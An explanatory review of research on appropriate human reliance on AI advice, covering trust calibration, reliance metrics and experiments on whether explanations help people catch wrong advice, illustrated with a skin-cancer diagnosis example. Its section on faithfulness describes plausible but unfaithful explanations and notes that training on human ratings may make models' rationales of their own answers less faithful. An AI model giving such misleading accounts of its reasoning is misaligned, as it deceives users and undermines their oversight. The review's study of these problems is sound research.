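# Appropriate reliance on AI systems: how explanations of mechanisms and failure modes affect trust in high-stakes decisions

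## What is appropriate reliance, and what kinds of explanation can an AI system give?

Appropriate reliance on an AI system means following its advice when that is warranted and overriding it otherwise. For example, a physician examines and photographs a dark spot on a patient's back. An image-classification system labels the spot "malignant", but it looks harmless to her. She can follow the system and cut the spot out for a biopsy, or override it and send the patient home. The patient has a needless operation if she follows the system when it is wrong, and a melanoma goes untreated if she overrides it when it is right.

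Many researchers have hoped that an explanation supplied with the output would help her choose. For example, *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) proposes that a diagnostic system should explain its decision in detail, as a radiologist does by setting out the findings in a report, instead of giving only the diagnosis.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Researchers who study automation distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See described trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach her goals when the situation is uncertain and she could lose something. They borrowed a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. The physician may trust the system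 but not use it, because uploading the photograph takes longer than the appointment. She may also follow it despite distrusting it, because her hospital requires a biopsy for every flagged spot.

Researchers have often conflated trust and reliance. In *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) cite one experiment that measured "trust" by the share of machine predictions people followed, and another that used a survey scale. Neither measure can substitute for the other, because the physician may report trusting the advice and still not act on it, or act on it for reasons other than trust.

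Trustworthiness, by contrast, is a property of the system, and *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) stresses that users' trust does not automatically match it. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, tie trustworthiness to a "contract", a stated thing that the system is supposed to do. The skin system might fulfil the contract "recognises melanoma in sharp photographs of pale skin" but not "recognises melanoma on any skin". Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it, and they propose testing this by making the system worse and seeing whether trust falls. If the physician trusts the system because the screen looks well designed, making the system worse would not reduce her trust. Her trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the system is excellent and never fails her.

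Overreliance means following wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting right advice. Both terms describe what a person did, not why. One cause of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's advice instead of looking and thinking for oneself. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, identifies this bias as a cause of harms ranging from false legal accusations to deaths. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) name people's confidence in their own ability and a general aversion to algorithms as causes of underreliance.

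Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. They add that a good match on average is not enough. Suppose the system is right about 95 of 100 ordinary moles but only 55 of 100 spots under a fingernail. A physician who trusts every output moderately will trust the system too little on the moles and too much on the nails. Lee and See would say that her trust has poor resolution, because large differences in capability produce almost no difference in trust.

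### From autopilots to AI advice

These terms are older than current AI. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) traces them to the computer-based decision aids of the 1980s, whose users tended to accept advice even when it was plainly wrong or irrelevant. Researchers called this "automation bias" or "automation-induced complacency". The phrase "trust calibration" became established around 1994.

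In 1997 the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and the engineer Victor Riley distinguished three ways people go wrong with automation. Misuse is relying on it too much, and disuse is neglecting it when it could have helped. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without regard for the effect on the people who have to supervise it.

Their account of disuse applies to the physician. They wrote that false alarms commonly cause disuse, and that false alarms multiply when designers ignore how rare the condition is. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 spots she photographs are malignant, and that the system flags 18 of those 20 along with a tenth of the 980 harmless ones. It then raises 116 alarms, 98 of them false. A physician who gets more than five false alarms for every true one may well stop heeding them, although a flagged spot is nearly eight times as likely to be malignant as an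 average one.

Lee and See considered both overreliance and underreliance on automation. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the ship's navigation system malfunctioned, and it drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Paper-mill operators, by contrast, rejected automated controllers. Lee and See's first piece of advice to designers was "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." They wrote that for this a person needs three types of information: what the automation does and how reliably (performance), how it works (process), and what its designers built it for (purpose). They expected people to reason from one type to another, for instance by using their understanding of the process to estimate performance. Much of the later case for explaining AI systems rests on that expectation.

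Mehrotra and colleagues found no single agreed definition of appropriate trust, and Raees and Papangelis describe the measures of appropriate reliance as fragmented. Reliance is usually considered appropriate when a person accepts correct advice and rejects incorrect advice. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this outcome-graded reliance and object to it. For example, a system may give the same advice on two loan applications that are identical in every recorded detail, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition, following the advice was appropriate in only one of the cases, although nobody could have told them apart.

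They prefer strategy-graded reliance, which is appropriate when the person follows the system wherever she can expect it to do better than she would. This standard is more sensible for judging a physician's conduct, since she must act before the pathologist reports. It is also harder to apply, because it depends on how well she can estimate the system's accuracy and her own for the particular spot she is examining. On this view, an explanation is useful to her if it improves those estimates.

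### What the physician could receive

At least six kinds of information are called explanations or accompany them. They differ in what they describe, where they come from and how thoroughly a busy clinician could check them.

| What she receives | Subject | Where it comes from | What she could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map (a feature attribution) | This case | A calculation of which parts of the photograph most influenced the output | Whether the marked area lies on the spot; not whether the map is accurate |
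| Stated rationale | This case | Text that a model generates | Whether the features it mentions are there; not whether they produced the output |
| Similar past cases, or sources | This case | An archive with biopsy results, or the medical literature | Most of it: she can open the records and compare |
| Internal-mechanism explanation | This case or the system | Researchers' analysis of the model's activations or weights | Almost nothing without access to the model and special training |
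| Documentation | The system | The developer's description and test results | The results against published trials or her clinic's own records, though not during the visit |
| Failure-mode disclosure | The system, on a certain kind of case | An analysis of past errors | Whether this patient falls under the warning; not the error rate itself |

The heat map, the stated rationale and the internal-mechanism explanation all concern what Lee and See called process. The internal-mechanism explanation goes furthest into the model, drawing on activations (the numbers a network computes while it processes the photograph) or weights (the numbers fixed by training). Documentation covers performance and purpose. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues list several standard forms, including model cards, which report how a trained model performs, and datasheets, which describe the data used to build it.

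"Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence" compares trusting an AI system for its reasoning or its record to two ways of trusting a doctor. A patient may trust a doctor because she cites respected studies for what she recommends, or because she has a long record of correct diagnoses. Trust based on reasoning works only if the user understands the system's real reasoning and already has some idea of what good reasoning would look like. Trust based on a record works only if the record comes from cases like the ones the user will meet.

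Lee and See's scheme covers information about the automation, so it leaves out past cases and sources, which are evidence about the patient's condition. The physician can weigh this evidence with the skills she already has. If the system shows her ten similar skin lesions with their biopsy results, she can judge how similar they are to her patient's. Fok and Weld regard this kind of checking as the main thing an explanation can offer in a single decision. Whether an explanation allows it depends more on the task than on the format, as two of their examples show. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to verify where Albert Einstein was born, but highlighted words of praise can't verify that a film review is favourable, since the rest of the review may be damning. Diagnosing a skin lesion is more like judging the review, because past cases can shift the physician's estimate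 but only a biopsy can verify the diagnosis.

Disclosing a system's failure modes works differently, by telling users when the system is likely to be wrong. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues imagine a model that is no more accurate than a coin toss but whose errors follow a pattern. Once users know the pattern, they can tell which outputs to accept, and the model becomes useful without any change to it. Fok and Weld give the example of experienced photographers, who leave the camera on automatic exposure but override it in snow. The physician likewise needs a warning specific enough to apply and the ability to recognise when it does.

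### Faithful and convincing explanations

How accurately an explanation reflects the process behind a system's output is separate from how persuasive it is to the reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call the first property faithfulness and the second plausibility.

Suppose the skin system has learned a shortcut. In its training photographs, doctors had often laid a ruler beside the spots that worried them, and the system now responds to rulers. A faithful heat map would highlight the ruler. The physician would see that the system was responding to something irrelevant and rightly discount its output, though the spot might still be malignant. An unfaithful map that highlighted the spot's ragged edge would look medically sound and hide the fault. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) warns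 that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may deceive users about how a model behaves. Jacovi and Goldberg think this may be the worst kind of explanation when a decision has legal consequences, as when a judge reads an explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

The physician cannot tell the two maps apart by looking. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation's faithfulness would not need the explanation. Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, for example by erasing the areas a heat map marks as most important and checking whether the output changes. Such tests rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats their validity as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation to be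 perfectly faithful, since every explanation simplifies, and they call for judging faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no.

The difficulty is greater with stated rationales, because language models are best at producing fluent text. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests that training on human ratings of answers may make models' explanations of their own answers less faithful.

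Researchers disagree about how much faithfulness matters to the physician. Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision it matters less than whether she can check the answer. An invented rationale may help her if it directs her to a feature she can see and assess, whereas a faithful account of a million weights would not. Jacovi and Goldberg grant that an unfaithful explanation can be useful. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when it is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would learn to accept the nicer-looking explanations and so do better, but they would know nothing true about how the system works. The two positions are compatible if we separate the purposes an explanation serves. Checkable evidence may be enough for a decision about this patient, but deciding whether the clinic should keep using the system, or whether it will work with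 a new camera, requires an account that is true of the model.

An explanation can raise trust without serving either purpose. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues include increasing distrust in a system that does not deserve trust among the aims of explanation, and the map of the ruler does this. Some invented figures show how an explanation that raises trust can make decisions worse. Suppose the system is right in 80 of 100 cases, and the physician, seeing only its output, follows 70 of the right answers and 6 of the wrong ones. There are only two options, so she is correct whenever she overrides a wrong answer, and she makes 84 correct decisions (70 + 14). Now suppose every output comes with a persuasive rationale, and she follows 79 of the right answers and 18 of the wrong ones. She trusts the system more and follows it in 97 cases instead of 76, but she makes only 81 correct decisions (79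 + 2).

If the physician had been much weaker than the system, the same persuasion would have improved the results. Fok and Weld make this point about systems that outperform their users, but they doubt that someone who trusts a system blindly because of its explanation is exercising meaningful oversight.

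## How do researchers measure whether reliance is appropriate?

In most experiments on appropriate reliance, participants first judge each case alone, then see the AI system's advice and keep or change their answer. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour, and 20 used this design.

Researchers collect the first answer because a person can agree with a system without relying on it. If the physician already thinks a spot is malignant and the system labels it malignant too, her final answer matches the advice, but she would have ordered the biopsy anyway. Researchers can tell whose judgement she followed only when her first answer differs from the system's.

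### Two ratios

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, derive two ratios from these disagreements. Relative AI reliance is how often a person switches to the advice when her first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is how often she keeps her first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong.

Low relative AI reliance indicates underreliance, and low relative self-reliance indicates overreliance. Someone who always follows the system's advice scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance, and someone who never follows it scores the reverse. To score well on both, a person has to tell good advice from bad.

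An invented example shows why one number is not enough. The physician and the skin system each judge the same 100 spots. Without advice, she gets 70 right, and the system gets 80 right. She keeps her answer whenever the system agrees with it, so the advice can change the result only in the 34 cases where they disagree. The table shows how many of her final answers are right when she sees only the advice, when she also sees an explanation, and when she picks the better answer every time.

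| First judgements | Cases | Right without explanation | Right with explanation | Right with perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 58 | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| Only the system right | 22 | 11 | 18 | 22 |
| Only the physician right | 12 | 9 | 4 | 12 |
| Neither right | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 78 | 80 | 92 |

The explanation raises her relative AI reliance from 50% to 82% and lowers her relative self-reliance from 75% to 33%. She gets two more cases right, which researchers who looked only at accuracy would count as a modest success. However, her new total of 80 only matches what the system achieves without her. If the clinic employs her to catch the system's mistakes, the explanation has made her worse at the job, because she now accepts 8 of the 12 system errors that she had avoided on her own, compared with 3 before.

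Complementary performance means a result better than either the person or the system achieves alone. Because the system is the stronger of the two here, she achieves this only if she corrects its errors more often than she rejects its right advice. Without the explanation, she corrects 9 errors and rejects right advice 11 times. With it, she does each 4 times, so her results are no better than the system's alone. Schemmer and colleagues would not call her reliance appropriate in either condition, because they reserve the term for complementary performance.

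Older measures count every acceptance of wrong advice as overreliance, even in the "neither right" cases. Ten of the 22 experiments in the review used this approach, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view. By this measure, the physician overrelies on 11 of the system's 20 errors without the explanation and 16 with it. Each count includes eight cases that she had already got wrong by herself, so the system did not mislead her in those. Another ten experiments used the two ratios, which leave such cases out.

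Schemmer and colleagues measured these ratios in 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the system's verdict. The others also saw a feature attribution, which highlighted the words that had most influenced the verdict. Relative AI reliance was 30% without highlighting and 39% with it, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Relative self-reliance was 72% without highlighting and 69% with it, which could easily be chance. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and neither achieved complementary performance.

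Schemmer and colleagues concluded that the highlighting had not simply made people more compliant, since that would also have reduced self-reliance. This is plausible, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall in self-reliance of about ten percentage points.

### How accuracy and reliance come apart

Two explanations can produce the same accuracy through opposite behaviour. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) give the example of a system that is right 70% of the time, used by people who cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones. These people follow half of its advice and are right half of the time. Each of two imaginary explanations then raises their accuracy to 60%.

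People given one explanation follow only 30% of the system's advice. They reject all of its wrong advice, but also much of its correct advice. People given the other explanation follow 90% of the advice, including all the wrong advice, and the few recommendations they override are all correct. Both groups are equally accurate, but only the first would protect a hospital against the system's errors.

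Schoeffer and colleagues separate the quantity of reliance (how much advice people follow) from its quality (how well they choose what to follow). They show that when people cannot tell right advice from wrong and the system is better than chance at choosing between two options, people's expected accuracy rises steadily with the share of advice they follow. If the system is right 70% of the time, people who follow 70% of its advice at random are right 58% of the time, and people who follow all of it are right 70% of the time. An explanation can therefore improve accuracy merely by getting people to follow more advice.

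Much of the physician's improvement comes from following the system more often. In the 34 cases where they disagree, she follows the system 14 times without the explanation and 26 times with it. If she had chosen those cases at random, she would have averaged 74.1 right answers without the explanation and 77.6 with it. Following the system more often therefore adds about 3.5 right answers, but she loses about 1.5 of them by choosing less well when to follow it.

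There is also a limit to how much of a system's advice people can reject without doing worse than the system. If the system is right 70% of the time, anyone who follows less than 40% of its advice is bound to do worse, however well they choose which advice to follow. More accurate systems leave less room for useful overriding, and for one that is right 90% of the time, the threshold is 80%.

Schoeffer and colleagues also applied their analysis to published experiments. In one, participants followed 86% of the advice from a system that was right about 67% of the time, and their final accuracy was 61.5%. They overrode the system in about 14 of every 100 cases. The system had been right in 10 of those 14, so participants did about as well as if they had chosen at random which advice to override.

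### Judging the outcome or the strategy

Researchers who use the two ratios or the accuracy figures judge reliance by its outcome. Under Fok and Weld's strategy-graded standard, reliance is appropriate if the person followed the system where she could expect it to do better than she would. The same behaviour can therefore count as appropriate under one approach and inappropriate under the other.

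Suppose the physician knows that the system is right about 80 spots in 100 and that she is right about 70, but she can't tell which of them is more likely to be right about a particular spot. Her best strategy is to follow the system every time. She will then accept all 12 of the errors she could have avoided, and her relative self-reliance will be zero. Judged by outcome, that is the worst possible overreliance, even though she chose the best strategy available to her.

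Now suppose the disagreements follow a pattern. Spots under fingernails account for 10 of the 12 cases in which only she is right, and 2 of the 22 in which only the system is right. If she knows this, she should trust herself on nails and the system everywhere else, which gives 88 right answers (58 + 20 + 10). Following the system on a nail is now usually a mistake by either standard, and an explanation that revealed the pattern would give her eight more right answers than always following the system.

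Schemmer and colleagues accept that nobody can detect errors that occur at random, and they expect perfect scores on both ratios to remain a theoretical goal. Outcome grading is still easier to apply because it requires only an answer key. To grade a strategy, researchers must work out what a sensible person could have inferred from the information on the screen.

### Following too often and choosing badly

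In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) propose a way to measure reliance and argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance leads to contradictory diagnoses. If a person does better with an AI system than she would alone, but worse than the system would by itself, her performance suggests that she relies on it too little. Yet most of her mistakes may have come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that she relies on it too much.

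Guo and colleagues compare real participants with an imaginary rational decision-maker. She sees the same case, the same first answer from the person, the same advice and the same explanation, and she knows how these relate to the truth in general. For each case she chooses between the person's answer and the system's. The framework needs four scores:

- The baseline is the best she could do without looking at individual cases, by always siding with the system or always with the person.
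- The benchmark is the best she could do by looking at each case.
- The constrained benchmark is the best she could do if she had to follow the system as often as the real participant did when the two disagreed.
- The actual score is what the participant achieved.

The reliance loss is the score people lose by following the system too often or too rarely, calculated as the gap between the benchmark and the constrained benchmark. The discrimination loss is the score they lose by following it in the wrong cases, calculated as the gap between the constrained benchmark and their actual score. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between the baseline and the benchmark to compare experiments with different tasks.

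The physician's baseline is the system's 80 right answers. If the information on the screen is always enough to identify the better answer, the benchmark is 92, and her losses in right answers are as follows.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Advice followed in the 34 disagreements | 14 | 26 |
| Best possible score at that rate | 84 | 88 |
| Actual score | 78 | 80 |
| Reliance loss | 8 | 4 |
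| Discrimination loss | 6 | 8 |

Ideally, she would follow the system in 22 of the 34 cases where they disagree. With the explanation, she goes from following it in far fewer cases than that to slightly more, which halves her reliance loss. But her discrimination loss grows because she has become worse at choosing when to follow it. Telling her to trust the system a little less would address only her reliance loss, which is now the smaller of the two.

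Because every photograph is unique, calculating the benchmark of 92 directly from the results generously assumes that the rational decision-maker has hindsight. Guo and colleagues treat such a figure as an upper bound. For a lower bound, they group similar cases, find the better choice for each group, and check on separate data that the choice still gives better results. The fingernail rule is one such choice, and its 88 is a more realistic target than 92 for a physician who cannot see the pathologist's report in advance.

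Guo and colleagues reanalysed published experiments and sometimes reached a different diagnosis from the original researchers. Bansal and colleagues had given people AI advice on questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and suspected that explanations had failed to improve results because they led people to overrely. Guo and colleagues confirmed that participants followed the system too often, but found that nearly all of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. They used the upper bound for this analysis, but report that the more cautious method supported the same conclusions.

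They also examined an experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews, in which the system was consistently much better than the participants. Even the rational decision-maker would have gained very little from consulting the participants' judgements, so their failure to outperform the system is weak evidence against the explanations they saw.

### Questionnaires and behaviour

Many researchers also ask participants what they think of the system. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 included ratings, most often of confidence, trust, usefulness or mental effort. They conclude that such ratings do not necessarily show whether people rely on a system appropriately. For example, a person may rate a system highly because it tends to agree with her, even if both are wrong.

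At the end of the hotel-review experiment, Schemmer and colleagues asked participants how far they agreed with four statements, such as "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy", on a scale from 1 to 7. Average trust was 4.45 without the highlighted words and 4.40 with them, so the questionnaire did not reveal that one group had accepted right advice more often than the other.

Reported trust was a poor measure of appropriate reliance. Participants who reported more trust were more likely to switch to right advice but also less likely to resist wrong advice, so their ratings indicated how readily they followed the system but did not measure how well they chose. An explanation that raised trust scores could therefore reduce underreliance, increase overreliance or do both, and researchers could not tell which from the scores alone.

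Behavioural measures can have the same weakness. Eight of the reviewed experiments reported how often people agreed with the system, and eight reported how often they changed their answers after seeing its advice. Neither measure accounts for whether the advice was right, so they are hardly more informative about appropriate reliance than a trust score.

Questionnaires still help researchers find out why people behave as they do, since behaviour alone cannot show whether a physician follows the system because she trusts it or because her hospital requires it.

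### Artificial error rates and low stakes

The system in the hotel-review experiment was right on about 86% of reviews overall, but Schemmer and colleagues chose the 16 reviews that each participant saw so that its advice was wrong on eight. They did this because the system would have made only about two errors in 16 ordinary reviews. Participants were right slightly more than half of the time on their own, so each would have had about one chance to keep a correct answer despite wrong advice. One case is not enough to estimate a person's relative self-reliance. With eight errors, each participant had about four.

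This selection changes what the accuracy figures mean. People who saw only the system's verdict finished with 54% right, slightly above the system's 50% on those reviews. If the system had been right at its natural rate of 86%, with the same two ratios and with first answers that were equally good whether the system was right or wrong, they would have finished at about 64%, or about 68% with the highlighted words. Following the system every time would have given them 86%. Their reluctance to switch lowers their accuracy only a little in the experiment but would lower it a great deal in ordinary use.

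The mix of cases can determine whether an explanation appears to help or harm. The explanation raised the physician's accuracy by two points because she saw 22 cases in which only the system was right and 12 in which only she was. If researchers had selected 17 of each, the same changes in her two ratios would have lowered her accuracy by nearly two points. Anyone who knows the real mix can correct for this with the arithmetic above, as long as people behave the same way when the system's errors are rare. They may not, because people who notice that a system is wrong half the time may stop following its advice. Participants in the hotel-review experiment had little opportunity to notice, since they received no feedback after two practice reviews.

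Low stakes are harder to correct for. The participants earned 12 cents for each right answer on top of a fixed 5.83 euros, so judging all 16 reviews correctly would have earned them less than two euros extra. They also lost the same amount for either kind of mistake, whereas a missed melanoma is far worse than a needless biopsy. If the physician's 7 additional right answers each spare a patient a biopsy and her 5 additional errors each leave a melanoma in place, her patients are worse off even though her accuracy has risen. The framework of Guo and colleagues can account for this difference because it scores decisions by their payoff. But researchers have to use the payoffs that participants care about, or they will count sensible caution as a mistake.

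Stakes also affect how much effort people put into checking. Raees and Papangelis cite evidence that people overrely less when a right answer is worth the effort of finding it, such as when they want to avoid sending their boss an unprofessional email, than when they are labelling the mood of a tweet. Low-stakes experiments may therefore exaggerate overreliance. But physicians may not overrely less than participants in experiments, since a physician with a full waiting room has less time to check. This is hard to tell from the reviewed experiments, because 20 of the 22 used novices and 7 used simulated AI systems.

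Asking people for a first answer may change how they use the advice. People who have already given an answer may cling to it, and Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this contributed to the low rate of switching in their experiment. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on predicting whether defendants would be re-arrested, and found that participants who made their own prediction first had a smaller reliance loss than those who saw the system's prediction straight away. As Schoeffer and colleagues point out, many real decisions include no unaided first judgement, so results from the two-step design may understate how far people defer to a system when they see its advice from the start.

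## Do explanations of a recommendation help people tell good advice from bad?

Explaining a recommendation usually leads people to follow more of a system's advice, but it seldom helps them notice when the advice is wrong. The clearest exceptions are tasks in which the explanation lets people check the answer themselves. Most of the evidence comes from online studies of members of the public. Participants saw highlighted words, charts of influential features or a few sentences of text, and their decisions affected no one else. Clinicians know more and have more at stake, so they may respond differently.

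### Better than people alone, worse than the system alone

In early experiments, people who received a system's recommendations with explanations made better decisions than people working alone, on tasks as different as spotting fake hotel reviews and predicting loan defaults. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, gathered figures from seven such experiments and found that in each, the system alone did better than the people it helped. In one, people judging hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with help, but the system was right 87% of the time. The improvement could mean that people understood the explanations, or only that they deferred more often to a system that was more accurate than they were.

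In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that seeing how a model reached its answer could make people less likely to notice when it was badly wrong. Researchers had hoped it would help people catch the model's mistakes. Participants predicted the prices of New York apartments with the help of a statistical model, first for ten practice apartments and then for twelve more. According to figures that Bansal and colleagues gathered, people's predictions on this task were off by an average of $331,000 without a model and $232,000 with one, while the model alone was off by $200,000. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), Mishra, Holstein and colleagues attribute the missed mistakes to people concentrating on the model's reasoning instead of on the apartment.

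Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the system was about as accurate as the people using it, so that simply deferring to it would give no advantage. They recruited 1,626 people to classify beer reviews as positive or negative, classify book reviews the same way, or answer LSAT questions. The system was correct on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Some participants worked alone, others saw the system's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and the rest also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the most influential words, and for the LSAT, it was a short argument that one of the researchers had written. Participants earned money for every right answer. On the reviews, they also earned a bonus for getting more than 90% right, which they could not do by always following the system.

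On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone and 89% of the time when they saw the system's answer and confidence, which was also better than the system alone. When the system also highlighted words to explain its answer, they were right 88% of the time. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing just the answer and confidence in any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the system's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

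Bansal and colleagues also tested two refinements. They replaced the system's highlights with phrases a researcher had picked as convincing, and accuracy barely changed. They also highlighted evidence for both answers whenever the system was unsure. People then agreed less often with the system's uncertain answers but did not become significantly more accurate, perhaps because they still had to work out which of those answers were wrong. Still, among people judging beer reviews, 70% of those who saw both refinements together found the system's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

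### What the meta-analyses add

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, found a similar pattern across 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in performance with Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. People working with an AI system did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.23). Providing explanations made no significant difference to either comparison, and the paper suggested that researchers give explanations less attention.

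When people were better at the task than the system, the two together outperformed either alone (g = 0.46), but when the system was better, the two together did worse than the system alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments in which Cabrera, Perer and Hong gave people advice that was right 73% of the time. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the advice. People judging hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the advice, so they would have done better to follow it every time. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. If so, much of the ability to tell good advice from bad, which researchers had hoped explanations would provide, may come from a person's own skill.

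Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no difference on average, but that average covers very different kinds of explanation. They had too few experiments to test whether explanations help with some systems and not with others, so one kind could be useful even if many are not.

Explanations seem to help more in a follow-up on generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find the experiments, read them and extract the results, and checked samples of 30 papers at each step. Across 420 papers, the overall pattern was the same as before: people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). This time, though, people gained more over working alone when the system gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

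This is weak evidence that explanations improve judgement. It uses the same comparison as the early experiments, and an explanation can do well on that comparison merely by getting people to follow a system that performs better than they do. A stricter comparison requires measuring the system by itself, which only 54 of the 451 experiments did. Vaccaro and colleagues also caution that experiments with explanations may differ from the others in other ways, and they did not correct for multiple comparisons.

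### Right and wrong advice measured separately

In two recent experiments, researchers counted how people responded to right and to wrong advice, which shows more directly what explanations do. In the first, *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), participants predicted whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. They saw a table of the student's grades, family background and debts, gave a first answer, saw the system's answer, and then gave a final one. The system was correct for 11 of the 15 students. One group saw no explanation. The others saw which facts had most influenced the system's answer, shown as coloured highlighting in the table, a bar chart or a written description.

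Spillner and colleagues analysed answers from 283 participants, who were right 65.5% of the time before seeing the system's advice and 72.3% of the time afterwards, which was about as often as the system. When the system disagreed with them, they switched to its answer more often if it was right than if it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell good advice from bad. The table shows how that ability varied with the form of the explanation and people's experience of AI.

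| Participants | Switched when the advice was right | Switched when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 48% | 34% |
| New to AI, written explanation | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Experienced with AI, written explanation | 51.1% | 36.9% |
| Experienced with AI, bar chart | 53.0% | 59.0% |

People new to AI who read written explanations gave up correct answers for wrong ones almost as readily as the reverse. They switched to correct advice in 76.7% of cases where their first answer was wrong (what Schemmer and colleagues call relative AI reliance), but kept a correct first answer in only 26.7% of cases where the advice was wrong (relative self-reliance). Experience with AI did not always protect people, since experienced participants who saw bar charts switched slightly more often to wrong advice than to right advice.

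These figures come from an exploratory analysis of small groups, and Spillner and colleagues did not test the differences statistically. The participants who saw text and bar charts also took part in a later round than the others, and a different model produced their advice, so the model may account for some of the difference between formats. It can't account for the narrow gap between right and wrong advice among newcomers who read text, since they all used the same model.

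In the second experiment, Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. A language model had advised on each car and gave correct advice on 75% of them. Half of the participants also saw a written explanation. Independently of this, half saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details, in addition to the overall one.

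Explanations raised the share of correct decisions from 61.8% to 63.9% among people who saw only the overall verdict, and from 63.1% to 66.9% among people who also saw the separate verdicts. Mishra and colleagues call this share appropriate reliance, but for a choice between two options it is the same as accuracy. The combined improvement was barely statistically significant in a one-sided test.

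The improvement came from cases where the system was right. People followed right advice 69.9% of the time without an explanation and 74.6% with one. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Three quarters of the advice was right, so in every 100 decisions the explanations added about 3.5 correct ones where the advice was right and removed about 0.6 where it was wrong.

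The experiment neither shows nor rules out that explanations also made people slightly better at judging the advice. People followed right advice 9.9 points more often than wrong advice without an explanation, and 12.3 points more often with one, but Mishra and colleagues could not distinguish this change from chance. In every group, people would have done better if they had always followed the system. About two thirds of their overrides rejected advice that was right.

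### Explanations as a sign of competence

One account of these results is that people take an explanation's presence or professional look as a sign that the system is competent, so they see no need to study it. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which explanations with no useful content raised trust, and Fok and Weld cite evidence that an explanation can raise trust regardless of its quality.

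Spillner and colleagues found signs that many people were not studying the explanations. They hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87% of the participants who came across it did not follow it. Participants spent less than five seconds on the system's advice and explanation in 45% of all cases. The odds that people would switch to the system's answer were 6.5 times as high with a text explanation as with none, although the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 22. Highlighting, which conveyed the same information as the text, had no clear effect. This would fit with people responding more to how an explanation looks than to its content, but the comparison is less secure because the model changed between rounds.

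The hidden instruction makes people seem to read less than they usually do. It appeared with an easy case in which the system agreed with everyone's first answer, so nobody had much reason to look further.

If explanations only made the AI seem competent, they would lead people to accept more of both its right and wrong advice. This happened with the beer reviews, with the LSAT questions and among newcomers to AI who read text explanations. In the used-car experiment and in Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment, acceptance rose mainly for right advice. But neither experiment measured responses to wrong advice precisely enough to give strong evidence that explanations do more than make the AI seem competent.

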